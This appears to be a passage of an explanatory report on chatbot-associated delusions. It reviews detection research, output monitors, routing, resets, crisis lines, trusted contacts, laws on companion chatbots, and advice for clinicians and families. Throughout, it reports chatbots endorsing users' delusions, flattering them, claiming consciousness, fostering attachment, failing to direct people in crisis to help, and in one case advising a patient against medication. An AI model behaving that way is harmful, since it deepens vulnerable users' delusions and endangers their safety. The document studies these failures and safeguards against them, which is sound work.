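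In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could detect delusions themselves. They built 30 fictional users from features of 40 publicly reported cases and simulated 4,200 conversations with six models. Each conversation had a delusional version and a version in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional. Asked to judge whether the user was delusional, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from the non-delusional versions, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of those from the delusional versions. Both are small models that anyone can download, so these figures are weak evidence about the detectors that large companies use.

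The same simulations show that detection alone may not be enough. In the last part of each conversation, the fictional user talked about self-harm or harming others. When asked, the models rated the user as at least moderately distressed in 88% or more of the delusional messages. Yet OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in only 8.3% of its replies in that part, compared with 37.2% when the user had no delusion. It could recognise the distress, but instead of acting on it, the model usually went along with the delusional story.

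Safeguards may also miss gradual changes in a conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that companies often train and test safeguards on single crisis messages. A conversation that becomes slightly stranger every evening for a month may never contain a message alarming enough to trigger a safeguard.

Microsoft researchers have tried scanning the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for eight behaviours, including claims to be conscious, claims to have emotions, attempts to keep the user attached and promises of unconditional agreement. A classifier that needs little compute first picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks only those. In the main test, 86% of flags were correct and the system caught 76% of the replies it should have flagged,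 averaged across the eight behaviours.

This approach lets a company correct a chatbot that claims to be conscious without deciding whether the user is ill. Flags also clustered within conversations from the donated logs, so a company could respond to repeated flags and overlook a single odd reply. But agreeing with a delusion is not one of the eight behaviours, so a chatbot that calmly helps a user decode messages from aliens might show none of them. The main test also used replies that the researchers had deliberately provoked, so a larger share of flags could be wrong in ordinary use.

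### Routing to a more cautious model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI has not published evidence that this helps people with delusions, but *DelusionEval* indirectly tests it. Moore and colleagues had new models take over conversations from the donated logs midway, much as happens after routing.

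Delusional behaviours appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies, compared with about half of GPT-4o's. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer lowered its rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Routing conversations to another model therefore seems worthwhile if that model handles delusions better, but a model's ability to reason at length is a poor guide to whether it does.

A router helps only if the classifier detects the problem. The test examined one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would react to the switch. Users attached to a chatbot's personality may resent a sudden change of tone, and someone who believes the program contains a conscious being may conclude that the company has locked it away. A brief explanation of the switch might reduce this risk, but nobody appears to have tested one.

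### Starting afresh or ending the conversation

Starting a new conversation removes the text that a chatbot would otherwise continue. This should help if Mehta and colleagues are right that a chatbot's own earlier statements contribute most to keeping a delusion going. Moore and colleagues found further support when they varied how much of the old conversation a model could see. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

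Neither result shows that starting a new chat makes anyone less delusional. The user still holds the belief and can explain it again in the first message, or paste in a description of the chatbot's personality, as one person in the donated logs did. Saved memories could also carry this information into the new chat without any effort from the user, but *DelusionEval* did not test them.

Summaries could also carry the problem over. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that a reply directed the user to help fell by 39%. Repeating the delusional story in the summary may have made it seem more settled. OpenAI's "safety summaries" may avoid this by carrying warning signs forward instead.

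Losing a conversation can also distress users. Research shows that losing someone they are attached to causes people distress comparable to bereavement, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies this finding to companion chatbots. For a user who believes the chatbot is alive, a forced reset could feel like watching it die. Encouraging the user to start a new chat seems safer than wiping the old one without warning.

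Ending the conversation is more drastic. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to close a chat in rare cases of persistent abuse, mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Anthropic instructed them not to close a chat when a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. The user can open a new chat straight away, so even if Claude ended a delusional conversation, the effect would be little more than a reset.

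Akpinar and colleagues warn that blunt measures such as suppressing harmful content can drive people to less restrictive services. But switching isn't always harmful, since consulting Gemini helped Allan Brooks give up his theory.

Some proposals are narrower than closing the chat. Moore and colleagues propose limiting messages in which the chatbot expresses attachment or misrepresents itself as sentient. This would restrict some harmless fiction, but one of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that a character was real. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. If it plainly retracted its claims and admitted that it had invented the evidence, the user would have a correction and could continue the conversation.

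### Crisis lines

Companies can easily check whether a chatbot displays a helpline number, but finding out whether the number helped is much harder. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audits 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. It counts a failure when clinicians confirm that a user talked about suicide or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor an automatic banner offered crisis resources. This check is useful, but it still counts a conversation as a success if the user sees the number and ignores it.

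The audit also included a random sample of 600 conversations, to estimate how many failures the automatic systems had overlooked. If reviewers find no failures in such a sample, a standard rule gives an upper limit for the true rate:

3 ÷ 600 = 0.005, or 50 in every 10,000 conversations

OpenAI finds signs of psychosis or mania in about one message in 10,000, so a sample of 600 could easily contain none. The result might be more reassuring for a common problem.

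Many participants in the donated logs went through repeated crises while they were messaging a chatbot. Moore and colleagues conclude that giving people a phone number may not work for everyone, and suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join the chat directly. This would spare users a difficult phone call, but it remains a proposal. It also depends on users accepting that they are in crisis, which people with grandiose delusions may not do.

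### Trusted contacts and human review

OpenAI began to introduce its trusted contact feature on 7 May 2026. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user.

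The strengths of this design are that the user chooses the contact in advance, learns that an alert is possible and keeps the details private, and that a human checks for false alarms. OpenAI has not reported how many people have signed up, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards.

However, delusions do not trigger the feature, and extending it to cover them would be difficult. Marta, the invented bookkeeper, might have nominated her sister in the first month, when she only wondered about her phone. By the third month she believes that her sister is working with her manager, and she can remove her sister from the settings in a few seconds. People who have never been ill may see no reason to sign up. The feature would suit someone with bipolar disorder better, since they may know from experience what a manic episode looks like and want a relative to hear about the next one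 early.

Human review can filter out many false alarms, but the volume of flagged people limits its use. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 8.5 million people flagged every week in the screening example, the company would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers. A second automatic check could shorten the queue. If it were just as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 85% of the people flagged twice would be true cases. In practice, the mistakes would overlap, because text such as a novelist's scene about thought-stealing aircraft could wrongly trigger both checks for the same reason.

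Reviewers also see only text, so they can't tell whether someone has slept, what their church teaches or whether they can still doubt the belief. Mehta and colleagues say that any safety system based on such detection should include meaningful human review and a way for users to contest decisions. Appeals matter particularly here because if a company wrongly labels someone delusional, every objection they make may look like another symptom.

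### Privacy, forced help and the paranoid user

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a safeguard that looks for psychosis has to examine those messages. Mehta and colleagues, however, needed only a yes-or-no label for each message to fit their model, so an analyst could follow a pattern without reading the text. Scanning only the chatbot's replies can still expose what the user said, because chatbots often restate it.

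Forced help can also be dangerous. Adam Hourican had armed himself because he believed people were coming to kill him, and an unexpected visit from strangers might have seemed to confirm it. Alexander Taylor died in an encounter with police. A company that alerts the authorities based on a transcript could put a frightened person in more danger. But doing nothing may be worse when someone's life is at immediate risk, which is a reason to reserve alerts for the clearest cases and to tell responders what the person fears.

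Monitoring would partly confirm a persecutory delusion that someone is reading the user's messages. A user who discovered that a reviewer had read their chats could reasonably say they had been right about being watched. They might then trust their other suspicions more, or move to a service with no safeguards.

Finding out that a chatbot monitors conversations would be worse for users if the monitoring had been hidden. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend telling users when and why safeguards activate. It seems best to explain this in plain language before anything goes wrong, and to make clear who can read what. Some users will then say less, and no published study appears to have measured how many, or whether the explanation itself worries people prone to paranoia.

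### Contradiction, questioning or redirection

A chatbot that detects a possible delusion still has to reply. It could contradict Marta by telling her that her manager does not control her adverts. It could question her gently, perhaps by asking why her sister received the same advert, or redirect her from the adverts by asking when she last slept and whom she could call.

The best experiments on contradicting people's beliefs concern conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot could substantially reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory they chose. To learn why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults (*Just the Facts*, 2026). Each participant described a theory, explained the evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory. In the first experiment,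 the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard, with facts and arguments | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

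The effect clearly weakened only when the facts and reasoning were removed. The version without them relied more on stories and on appeals to consider the harm a belief might do to others. Presenting the exchange as a debate did not measurably weaken the effect, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. A single tailored message produced about 79% of the effect. This is encouraging for safeguards because one well-argued reply takes little time.

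Even among these volunteers, the effect was limited. In the second experiment, 23.1% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the standard conversation. The rest still leaned towards it or were undecided. The effect was smaller for people who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak and, in data from the 2024 research, for people who were less willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. People with fixed delusions would probably have both traits to an extreme degree.

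Facts should work better against a claim that anyone can check, such as Brooks's belief that his mathematics could break encryption, than against one about private events. A chatbot has plenty of information about the moon landings but none about whether Marta's manager paid off a technician. Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports that chatbots arguing for a conspiracy theory were, on average, about as persuasive as those arguing against it, though the resulting belief was reversible.

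Contradicting patients with delusions rarely changes their minds. The guidance that Aquilina and colleagues summarise advises against both bluntly confronting the belief and going along with it. Confrontation can make patients defensive and damage their trust in the person treating them. The guidance recommends acknowledging the patient's fear, exploring how the belief affects their life and steering them towards coping strategies and care.

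Reese and colleagues turn similar advice into rules for grading chatbots. A reply breaks the rules if it calls the user delusional, tries to diagnose them, or endorses the idea that they are in danger or have special powers. "That sounds very stressful" is acceptable because it responds to the feeling rather than the belief.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) gives an example of gentle questioning from a simulated conversation. GPT-5, instructed to respond carefully to a user preoccupied with a recurring image, replied that the image might feel meaningful but "doesn't necessarily have to represent something real outside your thoughts". Other replies were much vaguer, such as "That's interesting," which a user could take as agreement.

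Instructions can apparently improve a chatbot's replies, at least in simulations. Aquilina and colleagues tried several instructions on the four models that handled delusions worst. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its agreement with delusions. Agreement clearly fell when the model first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote itself advice on how to respond. But this method depended on the same unreliable judgements that produced so many false alarms and misses. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, affirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies without these instructions, though Claude was more dismissive of users' feelings.

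No published experiment appears to have compared contradicting, questioning and redirecting people with delusions. The evidence favours giving specific facts to someone who can still doubt the delusion, as Marta could in her second month. Once she treats every fact as part of the plot, asking about her sleep and encouraging her to see a doctor are probably more useful than another argument about adverts.

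### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required reminders and responses to suicide risk.

| Measure | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Notices that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours; a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | A notice where users might think the chatbot is human; a suicide and self-harm procedure with crisis referrals; for known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
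| China's draft rules | Proposed in December 2025 | A human takes over when a user mentions suicide; a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use; yearly safety tests and audits for large services |
| Letter from 42 US attorneys general | Sent in December 2025; a demand, not a law | Safeguards against sycophantic and "delusional" outputs, including independent audits and notices to users who received harmful replies |

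New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break it. California lets people harmed by a violation sue the company. Both laws cover companion chatbots, which they define by the social or emotional relationship a product can sustain. A company might dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT qualifies, even though many users treat it as a companion.

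Neither state's law requires companies to detect delusions. A chatbot could tell a user that he is the messiah and still comply with both laws, as long as it displayed the required notices and responded to any talk of suicide. The laws also require repeated reminders, for which the evidence is especially weak. They would do more good if they required companies to measure whether their safeguards work. California will do this in a limited way from July 2027, when companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. Those figures will show how often chatbots display a helpline number, but not how many users get help.

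China's proposed human takeover goes further than anything in the two American laws, and could be hard to staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On a service with 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. A rule triggered by any mention of suicide would send staff even more people, including students writing essays and people grieving for someone who died by suicide. That might leave staff little time for the people in real danger.

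The attorneys general's letter comes closest to addressing delusions. Moore and colleagues cite its demand that companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". Telling users afterwards that they had received such replies would be a new kind of safeguard. It might have shortened the episode for someone like Brooks, who wanted to know whether his discovery was real. But someone who already believes the company is hiding the truth could read the notice as a cover-up. The letter has no legal force, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, as eight did against OpenAI in October 2026.

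## What can clinicians and families do?

Clinicians can treat these delusions much as they treat any others, and also ask about chatbot use. Relatives can stay in contact, protect the person's sleep and get help early. No published trial appears to have tested a treatment designed for AI-associated delusions. The best-supported advice comes from trials of general psychosis care, and most advice about chatbots is expert opinion.

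| Advice | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Antipsychotic medication, including long-acting injections for people who miss doses | Randomised trials in psychosis generally |
| Talking therapy for psychosis and work with the family | Randomised trials in psychosis generally |
| Treating insomnia | Trials, many of them in people without a psychotic illness |
| A written crisis plan | Trials in severe mental illness, with mixed results |
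| Asking about chatbots and reading the conversations | Expert opinion and case reports |
| Limiting chatbot use | Expert opinion and a few case reports |
| Telling the chatbot in advance how to respond to a relapse | A proposal |
| Peer groups for people harmed by chatbots | Members' own accounts |

### Asking about chatbots

The American Psychological Association (2025) warned in a health advisory that people often use general-purpose chatbots for mental health care, though developers didn't build them for that purpose. According to Social Work Today, the association wants clinicians to ask patients about chatbots without waiting for them to raise the subject. More than three-quarters of psychologists in the association's survey had patients who had discussed using AI for their mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). But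 a patient is unlikely to mention a chatbot that has told him to keep his mission secret.

How clinicians ask about chatbot use probably matters, because a patient who expects disapproval may deny it. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), the social work researcher Shaddy Saba suggests mentioning that many people use ChatGPT for emotional support and asking whether the patient has tried it. The psychiatrist Tom Insel adds that people often tell chatbots things they hide from others for fear of judgement, which may include suicidal thoughts.

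*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed set of questions. The questions cover how and why the patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, whether it has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. The framework is a teaching aid that nobody has validated, and its developers don't expect clinicians to ask every patient every question. The table combines some of its questions with others from the case reports.

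| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot do you use, and which version? | Whether the patient uses a companion app or a model known for flattery |
| How many hours a day, and how late at night? | Lost sleep, possible mania, withdrawal from other people |
| What do you use it for? | Whether it helps with work or has become the main confidant |
| What do you think it is? Does it have feelings or a purpose? | Whether the chatbot is part of the delusion |
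| Has it seen your experiences differently from the people around you? | Whether it has endorsed an unusual belief |
| Has it advised you about medication or treatment? | A reason for missed doses that the patient may not mention otherwise |

Asking every patient one brief question, and those with possible psychosis the full set, seems a sensible compromise. Spending one minute asking each of Vanderbilt's 215,712 mental health patients would have taken about 3,600 hours, or 128 hours for each of the 28 cases it recorded. Routine questions would surely have uncovered more cases, and the answers are useful for other reasons, but it makes the most sense to start with patients in a first episode of psychosis.

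Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, thinks people in early psychosis turn to chatbots because they want an explanation for what is happening to them. Hudon and colleagues include a relevant question, whether the patient has ever used AI to work out what is real. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that validating patients' experience may help them rely on clinicians and family for answers instead. A clinician can validate the experience without accepting the patient's explanation for it, whereas a sycophantic chatbot tends to validate both. For example, a clinician could tell Marta, the invented bookkeeper, that it must be frightening to feel watched all day.

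Karthik Sarma's group at UCSF is developing a screening questionnaire that, according to UCSF Magazine, borrows warning signs from gambling and gaming disorders, such as hiding the habit or failing to stop. It adds three possible signs: being unable to complete tasks without a chatbot, preferring it to family and friends, and trusting it over human experts or believing it is conscious. Sarma says none of these is necessarily a problem alone. The questionnaire may work better for dependence than for psychosis. Ms. A became psychotic after a night or two of intense conversation and might have shown few of these signs the day before.

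### Reading the conversations

Patients may tell a clinician that they use a chatbot without revealing what they told it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, argues that the clinician can then miss important clinical evidence. The Danish student's case supports this argument, since his psychiatrist understood how grandiose his beliefs had been only after reading the chat log months later.

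A log like Allan Brooks's is too long to read in an appointment. A clinician could instead ask to see the first mention of the unusual idea, the messages from the nights before the crisis, and anything about medication, then compare the dates with what relatives remember about sleep and drug use. The clinician could also check who introduced the idea, because a patient may credit the chatbot with a theory they typed themselves.

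Consent is essential because a chat log may contain years of private thoughts and details about other people. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) recommends that clinicians tell patients disclosure is voluntary and not require access to private conversations. A patient who fears surveillance may find it more acceptable to choose passages and read them with the clinician than to hand over a file.

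### Diagnosis and ordinary treatment

A striking chat log can distract doctors from other causes. The London doctors treating the man who had taken psilocybin checked his blood for signs of infection and for kidney and liver problems. According to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, they did not scan his brain, because his symptoms had followed heavy drug use and he had no confusion or neurological signs. Other patients, such as the 13-year-old girl with a fever and the man with bromide poisoning, needed wider tests.

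Doctors also need to look for mania, because it changes the treatment. Antidepressants and stimulants can make it worse, and a patient with bipolar disorder may need long-term medication to prevent another episode. One assessment may not be enough to make the diagnosis. The London team thought drugs had caused their patient's mania, but noted that only long-term follow-up could show whether he would have another episode without taking drugs.

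Ordinary treatment usually combines an antipsychotic with help with sleep, psychological therapy and family support. The psychological therapy tested in the most trials is cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which the patient and therapist examine distressing beliefs and how the patient responds to them. Its average benefits are modest, and NICE's *Digital health technologies to help manage symptoms of psychosis and prevent relapse* (2024) says access is very limited for some people. Insel calls talking to a chatbot about one's mental health "the opposite of therapy", because a chatbot flatters people and a therapist sometimes has to challenge them.

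The team that treated the young man who confided in Noah added four weekly sessions on how chatbots work. They told him they were concerned that Noah's advice about medication had put his health at risk, but avoided debating whether Noah was right. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that they chose long-acting injections on general principles, because no evidence yet exists specifically for patients whom a chatbot has talked out of treatment. It is also unclear how much the sessions on chatbots helped.

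### Limits on use and the case against abstinence

There is a reasonable case for stopping chatbot use altogether during an acute episode. The London ward's plan included "no ChatGPT", which its doctors compared to reducing noise or adding structure to the day. They recognised that the ban restricted the man's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use, the ban was temporary, and they kept it under review. The restriction continued with his consent once he was at home.

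After the acute phase, the young man and his team agreed on a more limited plan in which he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for brief tasks under supervision. Deleting the history stops old themes from coming back, but it also destroys the best record of how the illness developed. Saving a copy first, with the patient's permission, would preserve that record.

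Banning chatbots permanently is harder to justify. The Danish records describe nearly as many patients with apparently constructive uses as with potentially harmful ones. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a clinician's account of a patient who used ChatGPT between sessions for journaling prompts and sorting out priorities, while continuing psychiatric and psychological care. Hudon and colleagues cite a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which a small subgroup reported that it had interrupted suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, mostly from people without psychosis, so they show that some people value chatbots but not that chatbots are safe after a psychotic episode.

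Some psychiatrists are stricter. In a 2026 commentary summarised by Abesadze and colleagues, Keshavan and others support generative AI for people with serious mental illness or at risk of psychosis only as a supplement to care, with a clinician supervising. That is probably the safest rule for anyone who will follow it. But most clinicians can't supervise a patient's chatbot use at 2 a.m., and a patient who expects a ban may stop mentioning the chatbot. Treuer and Incze suggest reducing problematic use gradually, as with other behavioural addictions. This may suit a lonely person who needs time to find other company, but it is too slow for someone who is manic and has stopped sleeping.

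For patients who keep using chatbots, the American Psychological Association's June 2026 guide recommends checking a chatbot's advice against other sources and limiting use so that it does not displace sleep, work or social contact. Someone who has had a psychotic episode could also avoid chatbots after a bad night's sleep and avoid discussing the themes of the old delusion with them. The first precaution would have applied before both of Ms. A's episodes.

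### A plan written while well

Many psychiatric services help patients write an advance statement while they are well, recording what they want if they become ill again. Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues propose extending this to chatbots. Sapatkin explains that the patient, ideally with a clinician, would write standing instructions for the chatbot. These could list the themes of past delusions and the early warning signs, and give "permission for the AI to gently intervene". The patient could also write a message to their future self for the chatbot to display if those signs appear.

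Suppose Marta has recovered and writes a plan with her psychiatrist and her sister. She instructs her chatbot not to interpret adverts. If she mentions being watched or says she has hardly slept, it should stop discussing the subject and show her this note: "You were this certain last time, and you were ill. Ring your sister before you do anything else." Her sister has a copy of the plan that lists the same signs. Under the plan, her sister may call the clinic without asking Marta first and will look after Marta's phone overnight.

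The chatbot's part of the plan could fail if Marta deletes the instructions or opens a different chatbot. The chatbot may also fail to detect a gradual change, or interrupt an innocent question about advertising. A list of old delusional themes might prompt the chatbot to bring them up, and it gives the company a detailed record of her illness. It therefore seems wise to keep the instructions short and leave the details in the copies that people hold.

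Her sister's part has a firmer basis, because trials support involving families in psychosis care. Some trials of crisis plans that don't mention chatbots found fewer compulsory admissions, but others did not. The abstract of the original proposal, reposted by Ethical Psychology (2025), called for urgent trials. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) still present the plans as a proposal and recommend that clinical teams write them with patients.

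### What relatives can say and do

Arguing directly against a fixed delusion often fails, as it did for Marta's sister, because the person can fit the argument into the delusion. Meanwhile, the chatbot's replies stay patient and friendly, so each quarrel makes it more attractive by comparison. The London patient later wrote that he had begun "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors" as he grew attached to ChatGPT.

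Relatives don't have to pretend to agree. Marta's sister could say that she sees things differently, that Marta looks frightened and exhausted, and that she would like to stay the night. She could bring up problems that Marta may also recognise, such as missed meals or trouble at work, and spend some of their time together talking about other things. Offering facts is worthwhile only while Marta still has doubts.

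Sleep is a practical place to start, because a person who denies being ill may still admit to being tired. Relatives can suggest a regular bedtime, charge everyone's phones outside the bedrooms, and discourage caffeine, alcohol and drugs. Trials of insomnia therapy have found that better sleep can also reduce paranoia, though many participants had no psychotic illness. A person in a manic episode may be unable to sleep whatever the household does, and then needs a doctor. The London patient received sleeping tablets as well as an antipsychotic.

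Parents have more authority over a child's phone than relatives have over an adult's. Nebraska Medicine's *Why AI therapy can be dangerous for your mental health* advises parents to talk openly about how chatbots work, monitor their child's use, and watch for interference with daily life or time with other people. With an adult, relatives most need to keep the conversation going, and taking the phone away may end it.

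Relatives can also give clinicians information that the patient can't or won't. A short dated list is enough: when sleep changed, when the belief first appeared, which drugs or medicines the person took, and what the chatbot has advised. Relatives may have to mention the chatbot more than once before anyone follows it up. Clinicians can listen to relatives even when confidentiality prevents them from telling relatives anything.

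### When to seek urgent care

Some signs call for emergency help the same day:

- talk of suicide or of harming someone
- picking up a weapon for protection
- refusing to eat or drink
- several nights with almost no sleep, together with agitation or reckless behaviour
- confusion, especially with a fever or after taking drugs

Mortali and Da Silva, from the New York City branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, warn that people should never use AI in place of crisis support. In the United States, anyone, including a worried relative, can call or text the crisis line 988. A possible first episode of psychosis needs a psychiatric assessment soon, even if there is no immediate danger, because people who wait longer for treatment tend to recover less well.

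### Peer support

The Human Line Project's support group puts people in touch with others who have held similar beliefs and given them up. A former believer can tell a newcomer how convincing the chatbot was, which may be easier to hear than a relative's doubts. Relatives can join even if the person they are worried about refuses, and may learn what other families have tried. Hamilton Morrin is working with the project, among others, on better ways to respond to distressing AI interactions (ISPS-US, *Hamilton Morrin*).

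No published study appears to have measured whether the group shortens a delusion or prevents a relapse. Members can support each other but can't diagnose mania or adjust medication, and someone who feels better among people with similar experiences may put off seeing a doctor. Peer support doesn't compete with treatment when it is part of a clinic's care, as it was for the young man who confided in Noah.
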